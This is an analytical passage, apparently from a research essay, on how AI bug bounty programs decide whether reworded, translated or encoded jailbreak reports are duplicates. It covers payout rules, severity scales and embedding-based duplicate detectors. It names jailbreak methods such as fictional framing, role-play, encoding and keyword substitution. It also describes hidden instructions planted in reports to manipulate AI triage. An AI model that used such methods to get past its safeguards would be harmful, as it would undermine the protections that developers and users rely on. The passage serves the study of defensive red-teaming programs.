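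Combinations are also common among 0DIN's published findings. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic* is a single finding that describes role-play together with an encoding, among other methods. It is the closest published case to D, but it doesn't settle how 0DIN would treat D because it doesn't show whether anyone had already reported the role-play without the encoding. 0DIN's public list also has separate entries for character substitution with inserted line breaks and character substitution with manipulated system instructions, so sharing one method didn't make them duplicates.

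A program could count a combination in at least three ways. It could look only at the main technique, in which case D is a duplicate of A. It could ask whether the report contains any technique missing from earlier reports, in which case D is new if nobody has reported its encoding before. Or it could treat each distinct set of techniques as a finding, so that a fictional frame with an encoding is new even if the program already has a report of each alone.

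The last option again allows the endless variants that worried Google. Fifty techniques can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Many of these combinations would make no sense or wouldn't work, and some of the 50 techniques are versions of one another. Even so, a researcher with a working jailbreak could keep adding techniques from the list and submit every combination that still worked.

Some combinations deserve separate credit. In the Sapienza experiment, the most successful pair of techniques worked in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%, while the success rate across all conversations was about 14%. Twenty conversations with one small model are weak evidence, but two methods can plausibly succeed together where each fails alone. A report of such a pair would contain something that reports of the separate methods don't.

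A program could check this by removing one technique at a time. If D's encoded prompt still works without the fictional frame, the encoding alone is enough to jailbreak the model, and D has little to do with A. If A still works without any encoding, as it does here, the encoding may be unnecessary. But if the developer had since trained the model to resist A in plain text, D would work only because of the encoding, and the case for calling it new would be much stronger. Whether a prompt counts as a duplicate can therefore change when the model is retrained.

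One could also argue for treating D as new from the start. Giarrusso and colleagues connect encodings with mismatched generalization, a gap in what safety training covers. A fictional frame may succeed for another reason, so D could reveal a weakness that A doesn't. But encoding a known prompt takes almost no skill, which counts against treating D as new. Under HackerOne's standards for ordinary software, D would probably lose value as a trivial extension of A if its author had seen A. An author who had never heard of A would have put in real effort, but the program can seldom tell whether the author knew of A.

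### Wrong mergers and wrong separations

Any of these rules can wrongly merge two different findings or wrongly separate two reports of the same one. Most errors are mergers under a broad technique-level rule or a rule that pays once per effect, and separations under an instance-level rule.

When a program wrongly merges two findings, the later researcher unjustly loses the reward. Google's *Duplicates*, a page of advice for bug hunters, acknowledges that someone can spend "hours, days, or weeks" investigating a bug that turns out to be a duplicate, which is unfortunate even when the decision is right. A wrong merge can also harm the developer and its users, because a separate weakness may go unfixed.

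When a program wrongly counts two reports as separate findings, it pays twice for the same information. Its total number of findings then overstates how many different weaknesses the model has, which could mislead anyone who uses that total to measure safety.

Comparing the reward with the value of a new finding suggests how sure a program should be before it merges a report. Let *p* be the probability that the report is a duplicate, *R* the reward, and *V* the value to the program of learning about a new weakness. If the program pays, it spends *R* and gains *V* only when the report is new, so paying is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *R*, which means *p* is less than 1 − *R*/*V*. With a reward of $2,500 and a new weakness worth $10,000, the program should pay unless it is more than 75% sure that the report is a duplicate.

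The calculation assumes that the program learns nothing from a report it closes. In practice, it can reject B, C and D as duplicates and still add all three prompts to its training examples. It then gets most of the benefit without paying, and if it merged the reports wrongly, the researcher bears nearly all the loss. The program's main restraint is its reputation, since people who expect this treatment may stop reporting to it.

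For this reason, a moderately narrow technique-level rule that counts subjects and models towards severity, as 0DIN does, seems fairest. Paraphrase would not count as a technique. Translation and encoding would count only if the variant worked where the original failed. On the assumptions above, A would be the only finding among the six, E and F would add to its severity, and C or D could become a finding once the developer had dealt with A. The program would have to publish examples of this kind in advance, as Bugcrowd does for ordinary software, because the word "technique" alone is too vague.

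A program is more likely to notice that it has paid twice for the same finding than that it has wrongly closed a new finding as a duplicate. Both paid reports stay in its records, and an engineer who sees one change block both prompts may realise that they were the same finding. But nobody has much reason to retest a report closed as a duplicate unless the researcher objects.

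## What do AI bounty programs pay for, and what do they exclude as known?

Few AI companies publicly accept jailbreak reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies handled outside reports of vulnerabilities, using data up to August 2025 and product lists from the market-research firm Gartner to select the companies. Of the 264, 36% had no public channel for such reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaking, and three of those accepted reports of it.

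Companies accepted several other kinds of AI flaw much more often, as these counts from the survey show.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that the model follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
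| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accepted flaws that expose other people's data or the company's own property. The reasons given for excluding AI flaws of any kind included too little demonstrable impact (eight times), expected model behaviour (seven), poor reproducibility (five) and low risk (four). Two policies, including OpenAI's, excluded flaws that the company couldn't directly fix. None of these categories covers Google's difficulty with deduplication. Other companies may have the same difficulty without mentioning it, or they may never have accepted enough jailbreaks to encounter it.

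The survey probably misses some jailbreak bounties because companies often run them as private, invite-only programs. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see. They also sorted policy text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, but had no separate element for duplicates, so the survey can't show how many companies have a rule on variants.

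### Public bounties and private campaigns

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI misuse that wouldn't qualify as an ordinary security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks involving particular kinds of harm, and selects participants from the researchers who apply.

OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This favours the few jailbreaks to which a program could apply the ordinary fix test. OpenAI raised its bounties in November 2026 to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, but the increase was for vulnerabilities in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

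Anthropic similarly excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for infrastructure and code, but it gives an email address for reporting them and pays for some through a separate program. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant, pays $100 to $30,000 but excludes content-related issues. Microsoft still accepts reports of those issues through its general portal, under the heading "AI derived harm".

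A private campaign makes duplicates easier to manage. The company chooses the participants and the test, so it can decide what counts as success before any report arrives.

### Prizes for answering a fixed set of questions

Anthropic's model safety program judges jailbreaks by their effect. When Anthropic (2024) announced an early version, it defined a jailbreak as universal if it could get the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". The March 2026 version offers up to $35,000 per "novel, universal jailbreak" of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's safety classifier system. Its questions concern biological threats, and only accepted participants see them.

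Anthropic sets each reward on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers produced by the jailbreak are. The jailbreak must also be "novel" to earn a reward, but Anthropic doesn't define the term.

A fixed set of questions rules out most of the variants that would cause problems for an instance-level program. A researcher may have a hundred rewordings of a prompt that gets an answer to one question, but none of them passes the test, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether they are duplicates. Intigriti similarly advises its customers to base rewards for AI safety findings on the outcome rather than on how clever the jailbreak is.

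OpenAI has used the same kind of test for biology since 2025, but has changed the prizes twice. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. To win the main prize, a researcher had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a new conversation without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win a smaller prize. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, all on biology, and tested the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI turned that campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the main prize (OpenAI, 2026).

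| | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 |
| Test | Ten questions | Five questions | A predefined biosafety challenge |
| Universal jailbreak | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first | $50,000 |
| All questions, using several prompts | $10,000 to the first team | No set prize | No set prize |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

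OpenAI dropped the prize for using several prompts in April 2026. A researcher who covers the five questions with five narrow jailbreaks can now receive only a discretionary award. The change probably helps OpenAI concentrate on the most dangerous jailbreaks, and the company no longer has to decide how different prompts must be to count as separate.

In July, OpenAI dropped the word "first" from its main prize. Before then, it hardly needed a duplicate rule for that prize because it could pay the first researcher to pass without comparing their method with anyone else's. But a second researcher with an entirely different universal jailbreak would have had no claim to the $25,000.

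A single prize for the first winner suits a campaign of a few weeks, but a program with no end date would have nothing left to offer after one success, so it makes sense that OpenAI removed "first". Without that word, the announcement has no novelty condition, because it doesn't use the word "novel" either. Under a literal reading, OpenAI would owe $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and another $50,000 for a paraphrase of it. The company almost certainly doesn't intend that, so it must have a way to judge whether two jailbreaks are the same, or will need one when the second successful report arrives.

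During the change of models, between July 9 and July 27, 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were both in scope at $50,000. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether a prompt that worked on both would have earned one reward or two.

### When two people pass the same test

Several participants won the public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025 against a demonstration version of its classifiers. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model over eight days. Each of the eight levels had a question on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with different jailbreaks.

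Those two prizes add up to $30,000, but Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a "borderline-universal" one. The other two teams used several jailbreaks each. HackerOne doesn't explain how Anthropic divided the money or what made a jailbreak borderline, but Anthropic evidently paid for some later or less general successes despite the wording of the prizes.

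HackerOne lists encoded prompts, role-play and replacing harmful keywords with harmless ones among the particularly successful strategies. It doesn't say whether any of the four teams used related methods. If two teams did, the eight questions couldn't have distinguished their jailbreaks, because both would have produced the required answers.

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's current program gets the model to answer all the biology questions by combining a fictional frame with an encoding, and Anthropic pays the full $35,000. A month later, another researcher does the same with that frame and a different encoding. Anthropic might call the second jailbreak novel because its text or its encoding is new, or reject it because the fictional frame is mainly what makes it succeed. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a generalized technique, which favours comparing techniques, but the company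 doesn't explain how different two techniques must be to count as distinct.

A program that offers an effect-level prize doesn't have to compare submissions until two people have passed the test, which saves a lot of work. Anthropic's four winning teams form only six pairs, so it could have compared every pair by hand, whereas the 185 successful attacks in the Sapienza experiment form 17,020 pairs. Each remaining decision involves more money, though. At OpenAI, wrongly treating two submissions as duplicates can cost a researcher $50,000, ten times the usual maximum for a high-severity finding at 0DIN.

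A pass mark creates another problem when a variant improves on the original. 0DIN uses five standard tests, which cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. A result must reach 70% on a test to be eligible, or 80% on the copyright test. Suppose one person submits a fictional frame that scores 60% on two of the weapons tests, and another person submits a paraphrase of it that scores 75% on both. Both prompts use the same method, but only the paraphrase meets the threshold. If 0DIN counts the failed submission as an earlier report, the second person gets no reward for finding a version that works. If it doesn't, a small change of wording is enough to count as a new finding. 0DIN doesn't address this case in its terms or on its scoring page.

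### Who has to know about a jailbreak before it stops being new?

A jailbreak may be new to the bounty program but already known to the model's developer, or new to both but already posted on a public forum. Programs differ in which of these they exclude.

0DIN has the broadest condition of the programs that buy jailbreaks. A bug must be original, unreported and non-public, and it must affect the latest available generation of a model. A researcher can't copy a jailbreak from social media and sell it to 0DIN, even if nobody else has submitted it. Eligible jailbreaks start at low to high severity, and 0DIN generally pays up to $500 for low, $2,500 for medium and $5,000 for high.

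An old jailbreak that works on a new model still counts as known, despite the requirement that submissions affect the latest generation. 0DIN tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on its first day. It counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, two earlier Anthropic models, according to Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. The decline is encouraging, but its exact size is uncertain because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN could finish testing. 0DIN also sells information about jailbreaks, which gives it a reason to publicise how many still work.

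A researcher who noticed that one of those 11 jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 would have learned something useful, but 0DIN probably wouldn't have rewarded the finding because the jailbreak wasn't original. A program that requires originality has to retest old jailbreaks on new models itself, as 0DIN did, because outsiders have little reason to do it.

Anthropic is less clear about public jailbreaks. In May 2025, it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms, provided that the jailbreaks produced information related to biological threats (Anthropic, 2025). The March 2026 version of the program lists four purposes, one of which is to encourage people to use one legitimate channel for publicly available jailbreaks, but it offers the reward for a "novel" jailbreak.

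Anthropic may use "novel" to mean new to Anthropic, in which case the first person to forward a public jailbreak could earn the reward. Or it may want reports of public jailbreaks without paying for them. The second reading seems more natural, because "novel" is an odd word for something anyone can find on a forum. But the company uses the word "incentivize" about such reports and doesn't mention any other incentive, so a researcher can't be sure.

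Attackers can use a public jailbreak immediately, so the developer needs to hear about it at least as urgently as about a private one. But paying the full reward for reporting a public jailbreak would be risky. It would reward people for noticing jailbreaks instead of discovering them, and someone could publish a jailbreak and let a friend report it. A small fixed payment for the first report would probably get most of the benefit.

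Whether a jailbreak counts as new also depends on the vendor. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. A researcher could therefore earn two rewards for one jailbreak if two companies pay for it, whereas 0DIN would normally record a single finding with a higher score.

### Excluding a pattern before anyone reports the variant

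Microsoft's Copilot bounty program excludes publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that are already known to Microsoft or the wider security community. It also excludes "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations", so Microsoft can exclude a finding as known even if nobody has reported it before.

Suppose Microsoft is working on a general defence against instructions hidden in documents that Copilot reads. A researcher finds a previously unreported way to hide them and shows that an attacker could use it to steal another user's data. The report would be new under the first-reporter rule, but Microsoft could refuse to pay because it already knows about the broader pattern.

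The Copilot program already excludes most jailbreaks in a user's own session, either as content issues or because they affect only the attacker, so its exclusion of patterns matters mainly for attacks with a wider security impact. The same rule is still relevant to jailbreaks because it offers a ready-made way to handle endless variants. A program that adopted it could stop paying for jailbreaks that use fictional framing once it began work on a general defence against them.

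The argument for excluding variants of patterns Microsoft is already "investigating" is that another example adds little when engineers are redesigning the defence. But Microsoft may not have a defence yet, and the one it builds may not stop the new variant. Microsoft also doesn't list the patterns on the program's page, so a researcher could spend weeks on a variant that was ineligible from the start. The company describes these exclusions as typical and reviews each submission individually, which allows exceptions but makes the result harder to predict.

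Anthropic's bounty for infrastructure and code has a narrower exclusion for known issues. Claude Code, its programming tool, asks the user for permission before running certain commands, and researchers keep finding ways around that request. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic says it is working on a more general fix. It still welcomes reports, but will probably close them as duplicates "if they will be fixed by this effort".

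This stretches the meaning of "duplicate", because the report may match only a planned fix, not another researcher's submission. But Anthropic names the affected class publicly, and its condition allows payment for a variant that the fix would miss. Microsoft's wording applies whether or not the mitigation would stop the variant. Anthropic's version seems fairer for jailbreaks, provided that the company retests the closed reports after the fix. Otherwise researchers have to trust its prediction about a fix they can't see, and such predictions are much less reliable for a model than for a permission request.

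### Scoring reach and publicity as severity

0DIN's JEF score, which rises with the number of vendors, models and subjects a jailbreak reaches, counts at most six vendors and 15 models. If 0DIN tests that many, along with its five subjects, the formula gives these amounts for each extension of a jailbreak, assuming that the quality of the answers stays the same:

| Extension | Added to a score out of 10 |
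|---|---|
| One more model from a vendor already affected | 0.10 |
| One model from a new vendor | 0.52 |
| A second subject | 1.20 |
| Each further subject | 0.60 |

The first subject earns no points for retargetability on its own, so the second counts double. Testing a prompt on another model from the same company adds almost nothing, so a researcher has little reason to present each model as a separate discovery. 0DIN also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too prone to breaking content rules. Neither the terms nor the scoring page converts a score into a severity level, so a researcher can't use the table to work out how much an extension pays.

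Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a HackerOne program for such jailbreaks on June 30, when the company was about to restore access to the model after a dispute over a reported bypass. Anthropic distinguishes three levels of success against its classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a probably harmless request that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

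The draft of July 2026 rates each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If this score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
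- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The breadth score resembles 0DIN's treatment of subjects. If a researcher shows that one technique helps with five kinds of attack, Anthropic can record a single broad jailbreak instead of five narrow ones. But the analyst must first decide whether all five results come from the same technique, and the framework has no test for that.

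Unlike a novelty condition, discoverability scoring gives the full score to a technique that is already public. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a level between these for techniques that a standard red-team exercise (an organised attempt to break a system's defences) could find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

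This makes sense as a measure of danger, since a jailbreak that everyone can copy needs a faster response. But if a program used the scale to set payments, someone who copied a prompt from a forum could earn more than someone who spent months finding an equally powerful one and kept it secret. Such a program needs a separate novelty rule.

*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, an account of the program on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes discoverability as covering who reported a technique, how they found it and how widely it is known. By that description, if two researchers independently find the same jailbreak within a week, Anthropic has a reason to raise its severity, because it is probably easier to discover than the first report suggested. The second researcher would have provided that evidence even if Anthropic paid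 only the first.

The same jailbreak can also change in severity over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today ordinary scanners detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A program that paid according to the scale could owe very different amounts for identical reports submitted at different times.

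Anthropic can raise a jailbreak above its calculated level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk, so a variant that looks unimportant alone could still matter. In its two announcements, Anthropic invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for review, but it doesn't connect the score to a payment or explain how it will handle duplicates.

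### What the published rules leave out

The programs are easier to compare side by side. The entries for Anthropic's cyber program come from its announcements.

| Program | What it pays for | Novelty condition | Public jailbreaks | Wording that affects variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions, up to $35,000 | "Novel", without a definition | Accepts reports, payment unclear | None |
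| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | No amount announced | None announced | Full discoverability score | Breadth raises severity |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, $50,000 | None since July 2026 | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | AI misuse, with jailbreaks generally excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws, up to $30,000, with content issues excluded | Not already reported or widely known | Content issues excluded | Excludes patterns under investigation |
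| 0DIN | Jailbreaks, generally up to $5,000 | Original, unreported and non-public | Excluded | Reach raises severity |

None of these organisations says in these documents whether a paraphrase, translation or re-encoding of a jailbreak it has already paid for can earn another reward. Microsoft comes closest, but it excludes reports based on what its engineers are investigating, not on how similar two reports are. 0DIN gives the most detail about a jailbreak's reach across models and subjects, which answers much of the question about variants for other models and subjects but not about reworded ones.

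Under its published rules for code vulnerabilities, Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, and it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying issue. It can't directly apply the second rule to its jailbreak program, because the underlying issue there is unknown. The first rule would transfer more easily, but only after Anthropic had decided which reports were duplicates.

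The private programs may have fuller rules. In 2024 Anthropic promised participants detailed instructions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. A company might also keep its rules vague on purpose, because a precise boundary would show people how much to change a jailbreak to be paid again. That concern is reasonable, but a company could still publish a few general examples. Without revealing either prompt, Anthropic could explain whether a translated universal jailbreak is "novel" after it has paid for the English version.

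## Can software recognise two reports of the same jailbreak?

To apply any of these rules, an analyst first has to find the earlier report, and a large program has too many to reread. The documentation for 0DIN's *jailbreak-embeddings-base-onnx*, software that looks for duplicate jailbreaks, mentions a collection of 3,749 vulnerabilities. Checking every pair would take about seven million comparisons. Software can narrow these to a short list for a person to check, as HackerOne's matching tool already does for ordinary vulnerability reports.

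### How HackerOne's tool works

HackerOne's tool first searches the program's past reports in three ways. Keyword matching looks for similar terms in titles and descriptions. Semantic search compares meanings, so it can match reports that describe the same issue in different words. Technical fingerprinting compares details such as the affected endpoint, vulnerable parameter and exploitation method.

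Suppose a program already has report A from the earlier example, which places a forbidden request inside a fictional frame. When B arrives, a keyword search might find A if the paraphrase keeps some of A's unusual words. The same search would not find A from the translated prompt in C or the encoded one in D. A semantic search could match B to A, and also C if the software handles both languages. D is harder to match because its text has to be decoded first.

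But the tool searches whole reports, which usually explain the prompt as well as quote it. If the researchers who submitted C and D wrote in English that they had used a fictional story, the tool could find A from their explanations. A researcher who hopes to be paid for a variant can still describe it differently.

The tool then compares the new report with each candidate, weighing together the type of vulnerability, the target, the method of exploitation and the root cause. With jailbreaks, the comparison depends almost entirely on the method.

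Before suggesting a match, the tool checks that the proposed original arrived first. It ignores earlier reports that researchers closed themselves without a review. If the program resolved the original some time ago, the tool flags the new report as a possible regression, a flaw that has returned after its repair. A jailbreak program would need this check too, because later training can undo an earlier improvement, and without the check the program might reject a report of the returned flaw as a duplicate.

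Finally, an analyst receives the proposed original, a list of the main similarities, and advice on whether to close the report or investigate further. The analyst can accept or override the suggestion.

### What HackerOne's figures cover

HackerOne reports that its tool cut the median time for a duplicate check from 94 to 62 seconds. The tool suggested at least one possible duplicate for 92% of the reports it processed, and its "positive recommendation accuracy" was 80–95% with people reviewing the results. These figures come from a company post promoting the product and cover vulnerability reports in general. HackerOne gives no separate figure for jailbreaks.

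The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because HackerOne doesn't define it. If a suggestion counted as accurate only when the new report was a duplicate, roughly 74% to 87% of the processed reports would have been duplicates, which seems high. HackerOne may have processed mainly suspected duplicates, or it may count a suggestion as accurate if the analyst found it useful. HackerOne also doesn't say how many duplicates the tool missed.

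The time saved would probably matter less for jailbreaks. An analyst can compare two descriptions of an SQL injection in about a minute, but a jailbreak that works only occasionally takes far longer to reproduce than to read about.

HackerOne says the tool learns continuously from outcomes. This should help if analysts correct its mistakes, but if they accept a wrong match because the explanation looks convincing, the tool may learn to repeat the error.

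### Requiring proof of a duplicate

Splunk, which sells software for monitoring and securing computer systems, sets a stricter standard for its AI triage. Nitu explains in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that the AI needs affirmative proof that two reports have the same root cause and affected operation before it can call them duplicates. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the AI has to leave the result incomplete. When the evidence is sufficient, it posts a verdict to an internal ticket, where a person can still change it.

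Splunk's rule is meant to avoid missing a real vulnerability. It keeps a report that resembles an earlier one open until somebody decides whether it is a duplicate. A rule based on resemblance can close such a report even when the flaw is new.

Applied literally to jailbreaks, the rule would prevent the AI from closing any report as a duplicate, because nobody can prove that two jailbreaks have the same root cause. A program could instead require a test result, such as both prompts failing when an analyst removes the fictional frame they share. This wouldn't prove that both prompts exploit the same weakness in the model, but it would be better evidence than similar wording.

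Nitu also objects to claims such as "99% confidence" unless they come with a defined set of cases, known answers and measured errors. Splunk's process doesn't meet that standard for duplicates. Nitu tracks incorrect duplicate matches and corrected the mistakes that appeared in hundreds of test runs over two months, but gives no error rate.

A more precise figure comes from Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, in which AI triage agreed with human decisions 85% of the time on 764 reports with known outcomes. Those decisions were about whether to accept a report, and none of the system's eight stages checks for duplicates. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) has a similar limitation because it collected its 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid, to study why programs reject reports.

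Elastic thinks the most likely attack on its system is a report with hidden instructions, such as an instruction to raise the severity. Jailbreak reports make this problem worse because even one submitted in good faith has to include text that has already bypassed some model's safeguards, and a language model comparing two jailbreaks has to read both. Elastic's main protection is that its AI can't take any external action directly, which seems even more important for jailbreak reports.

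### Comparing texts as numbers

Semantic search usually relies on text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. HackerOne's engineers tried grouping the embeddings of vulnerability reports before they built their duplicate detector, according to Alias Robotics, whose agent software they used.

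The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, the formula is:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A bug bounty program can choose a threshold, such as 0.7, and treat any two reports that score at or above it as possible duplicates.

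Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and people usually can't say what any one of them represents. Suppose a model used only four. The first two measure how much of the text is about subject 1 and subject 2, the third measures how strongly it uses a fictional frame, and the fourth how strongly it uses some other method. Reports A and E are from the earlier example. Report G is from a seventh researcher, who got the same content as A by the other method.

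| Report | Method | Subject | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fictional frame | 1 | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| E | Fictional frame | 2 | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| G | Other method | 1 | (3, 0, 0, 1) |

Each vector has a length of √10, so the similarity of A and G is 9/10, or 0.9, and the similarity of A and E is 1/10, or 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would flag G as a possible duplicate of A and treat E as new.

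Both results are wrong under a technique-level rule but right if the program pays once per subject, so software that is accurate for one program can be useless for another.

The example gives the subject three times the weight of the method. The ratio is invented, but giving the subject more weight is realistic. In *SoK*, a study of how people construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain that a general-purpose embedding model places texts by topic, domain and requested content, which may not match how an attack works.

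### 0DIN's duplicate detector

0DIN has published an embedding model made to find duplicate jailbreak and prompt-injection reports. It converts each prompt into 768 numbers and compares prompts by cosine similarity.

0DIN trained the model in two stages. The first stage used 161,396 pairs of prompts from a public collection called WildJailbreak, each pairing a plain request with a jailbreak version of it, to teach the model to match prompts by their "underlying intent". For each pair, 0DIN treated the other prompts in the same small batch as mismatches, even if some used the same method.

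This stage should move A and G closer together and A and E further apart, as in the four-number example. That is surprising for a program that classifies reports by technique and scores a jailbreak higher if it works on several subjects. The second stage may have corrected this. 0DIN took 9,598 pairs from its own reports, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about 34% of them as duplicates. 0DIN doesn't say what definition of a duplicate Gemini used, so the labels may have followed the method, the content or both.

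0DIN then tested the model on 55 pairs that people had labelled, of which 10 were duplicates. The results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Duplicates found, out of 10 | Distinct pairs wrongly flagged, out of 45 | Share of flagged pairs that were duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 28 | 24% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

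0DIN considers 0.70 the best threshold because it gives the highest F1 score, which combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates. The score was 0.696, compared with 0.462 for a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI. Both scores are probably somewhat too high, because 0DIN chose each model's threshold using the same 55 pairs it scored the models on.

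A bounty program has reason to give wrong rejections more weight than they get in the F1 score. In the earlier example, the program should reject a report only if it is more than 75% sure the report is a duplicate. A match at the 0.70 threshold doesn't provide that much certainty. A match at 0.80 does, but at that threshold the model misses six of the ten duplicates. When the thresholds were set so that neither model wrongly flagged a distinct pair, 0DIN's model and OpenAI's each found only three of the ten. On this small test, the special training didn't help a program that wanted to avoid every wrong rejection.

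In real use, the program would compare each new report with thousands of earlier ones. The model wrongly flagged 11% of the distinct pairs at 0.70. If that rate applied to all 3,749 vulnerabilities, a completely new jailbreak would get more than 400 false matches. The true number is probably much lower, because 0DIN selected its training pairs from reports that already looked similar and may have selected the test pairs the same way. Still, a good score on 55 pairs doesn't show that the software could decide cases alone.

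0DIN warns that its test is small and that the results are only a rough guide. The model also reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could miss the difference between two long prompts that share an opening and differ later. 0DIN trained it only on single prompts and advises against using it for jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

### Removing the requested content

A technique-level program could try to remove the requested content before comparing reports. In the four-number example, it would set the first two numbers to zero. A and E then both become (0, 0, 1, 0), so their similarity is 1, while G becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) and has a similarity of 0 to either. The software would match A and E, which use the same method, and separate G, which uses a different one.

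The program could also decode any encoded text and translate every prompt into one language. C and D would then look almost the same as A. B's wording would still differ, but semantic search is fairly well suited to paraphrases.

This preparation can remove what makes a report new. If D works only because of its encoding, decoding it would produce a perfect match with A, which no longer works. The software should record each change it makes so that an analyst can see that D is A plus an encoding and check whether the encoding matters.

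Some jailbreaks would also be hard to prepare. Software can decode a standard encoding, but perhaps not one the researcher invented and explained to the model in the prompt. Translation can lose a play on words. In a long conversation, the forbidden request may never appear in one place. Some automated tools produce strings of characters that have no readable method. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on such ready-made triggers in a category outside their seven families.

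Removing the content assumes that a prompt divides neatly into a request and the way it is presented. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call these the goal and the framing in *Hiding in Plain Text*, and built software to separate them. They collected pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and pairs with the same framing but different goals. They then trained a small additional network on these pairs to split a language model's internal activity into one vector for the goal and another for the framing.

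This could help identify duplicates, since a program could compare only the framing vectors. Farzam and colleagues built it to detect jailbreaks by their unusual framing, and they don't test whether it can match reports. They also deliberately allow some overlap between the goal and framing vectors, because a story that makes one request sound natural may be absurd for another. When a researcher adapts the story to a new subject, software may therefore find a difference in framing that an analyst would consider trivial.

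### Grouping jailbreaks by method

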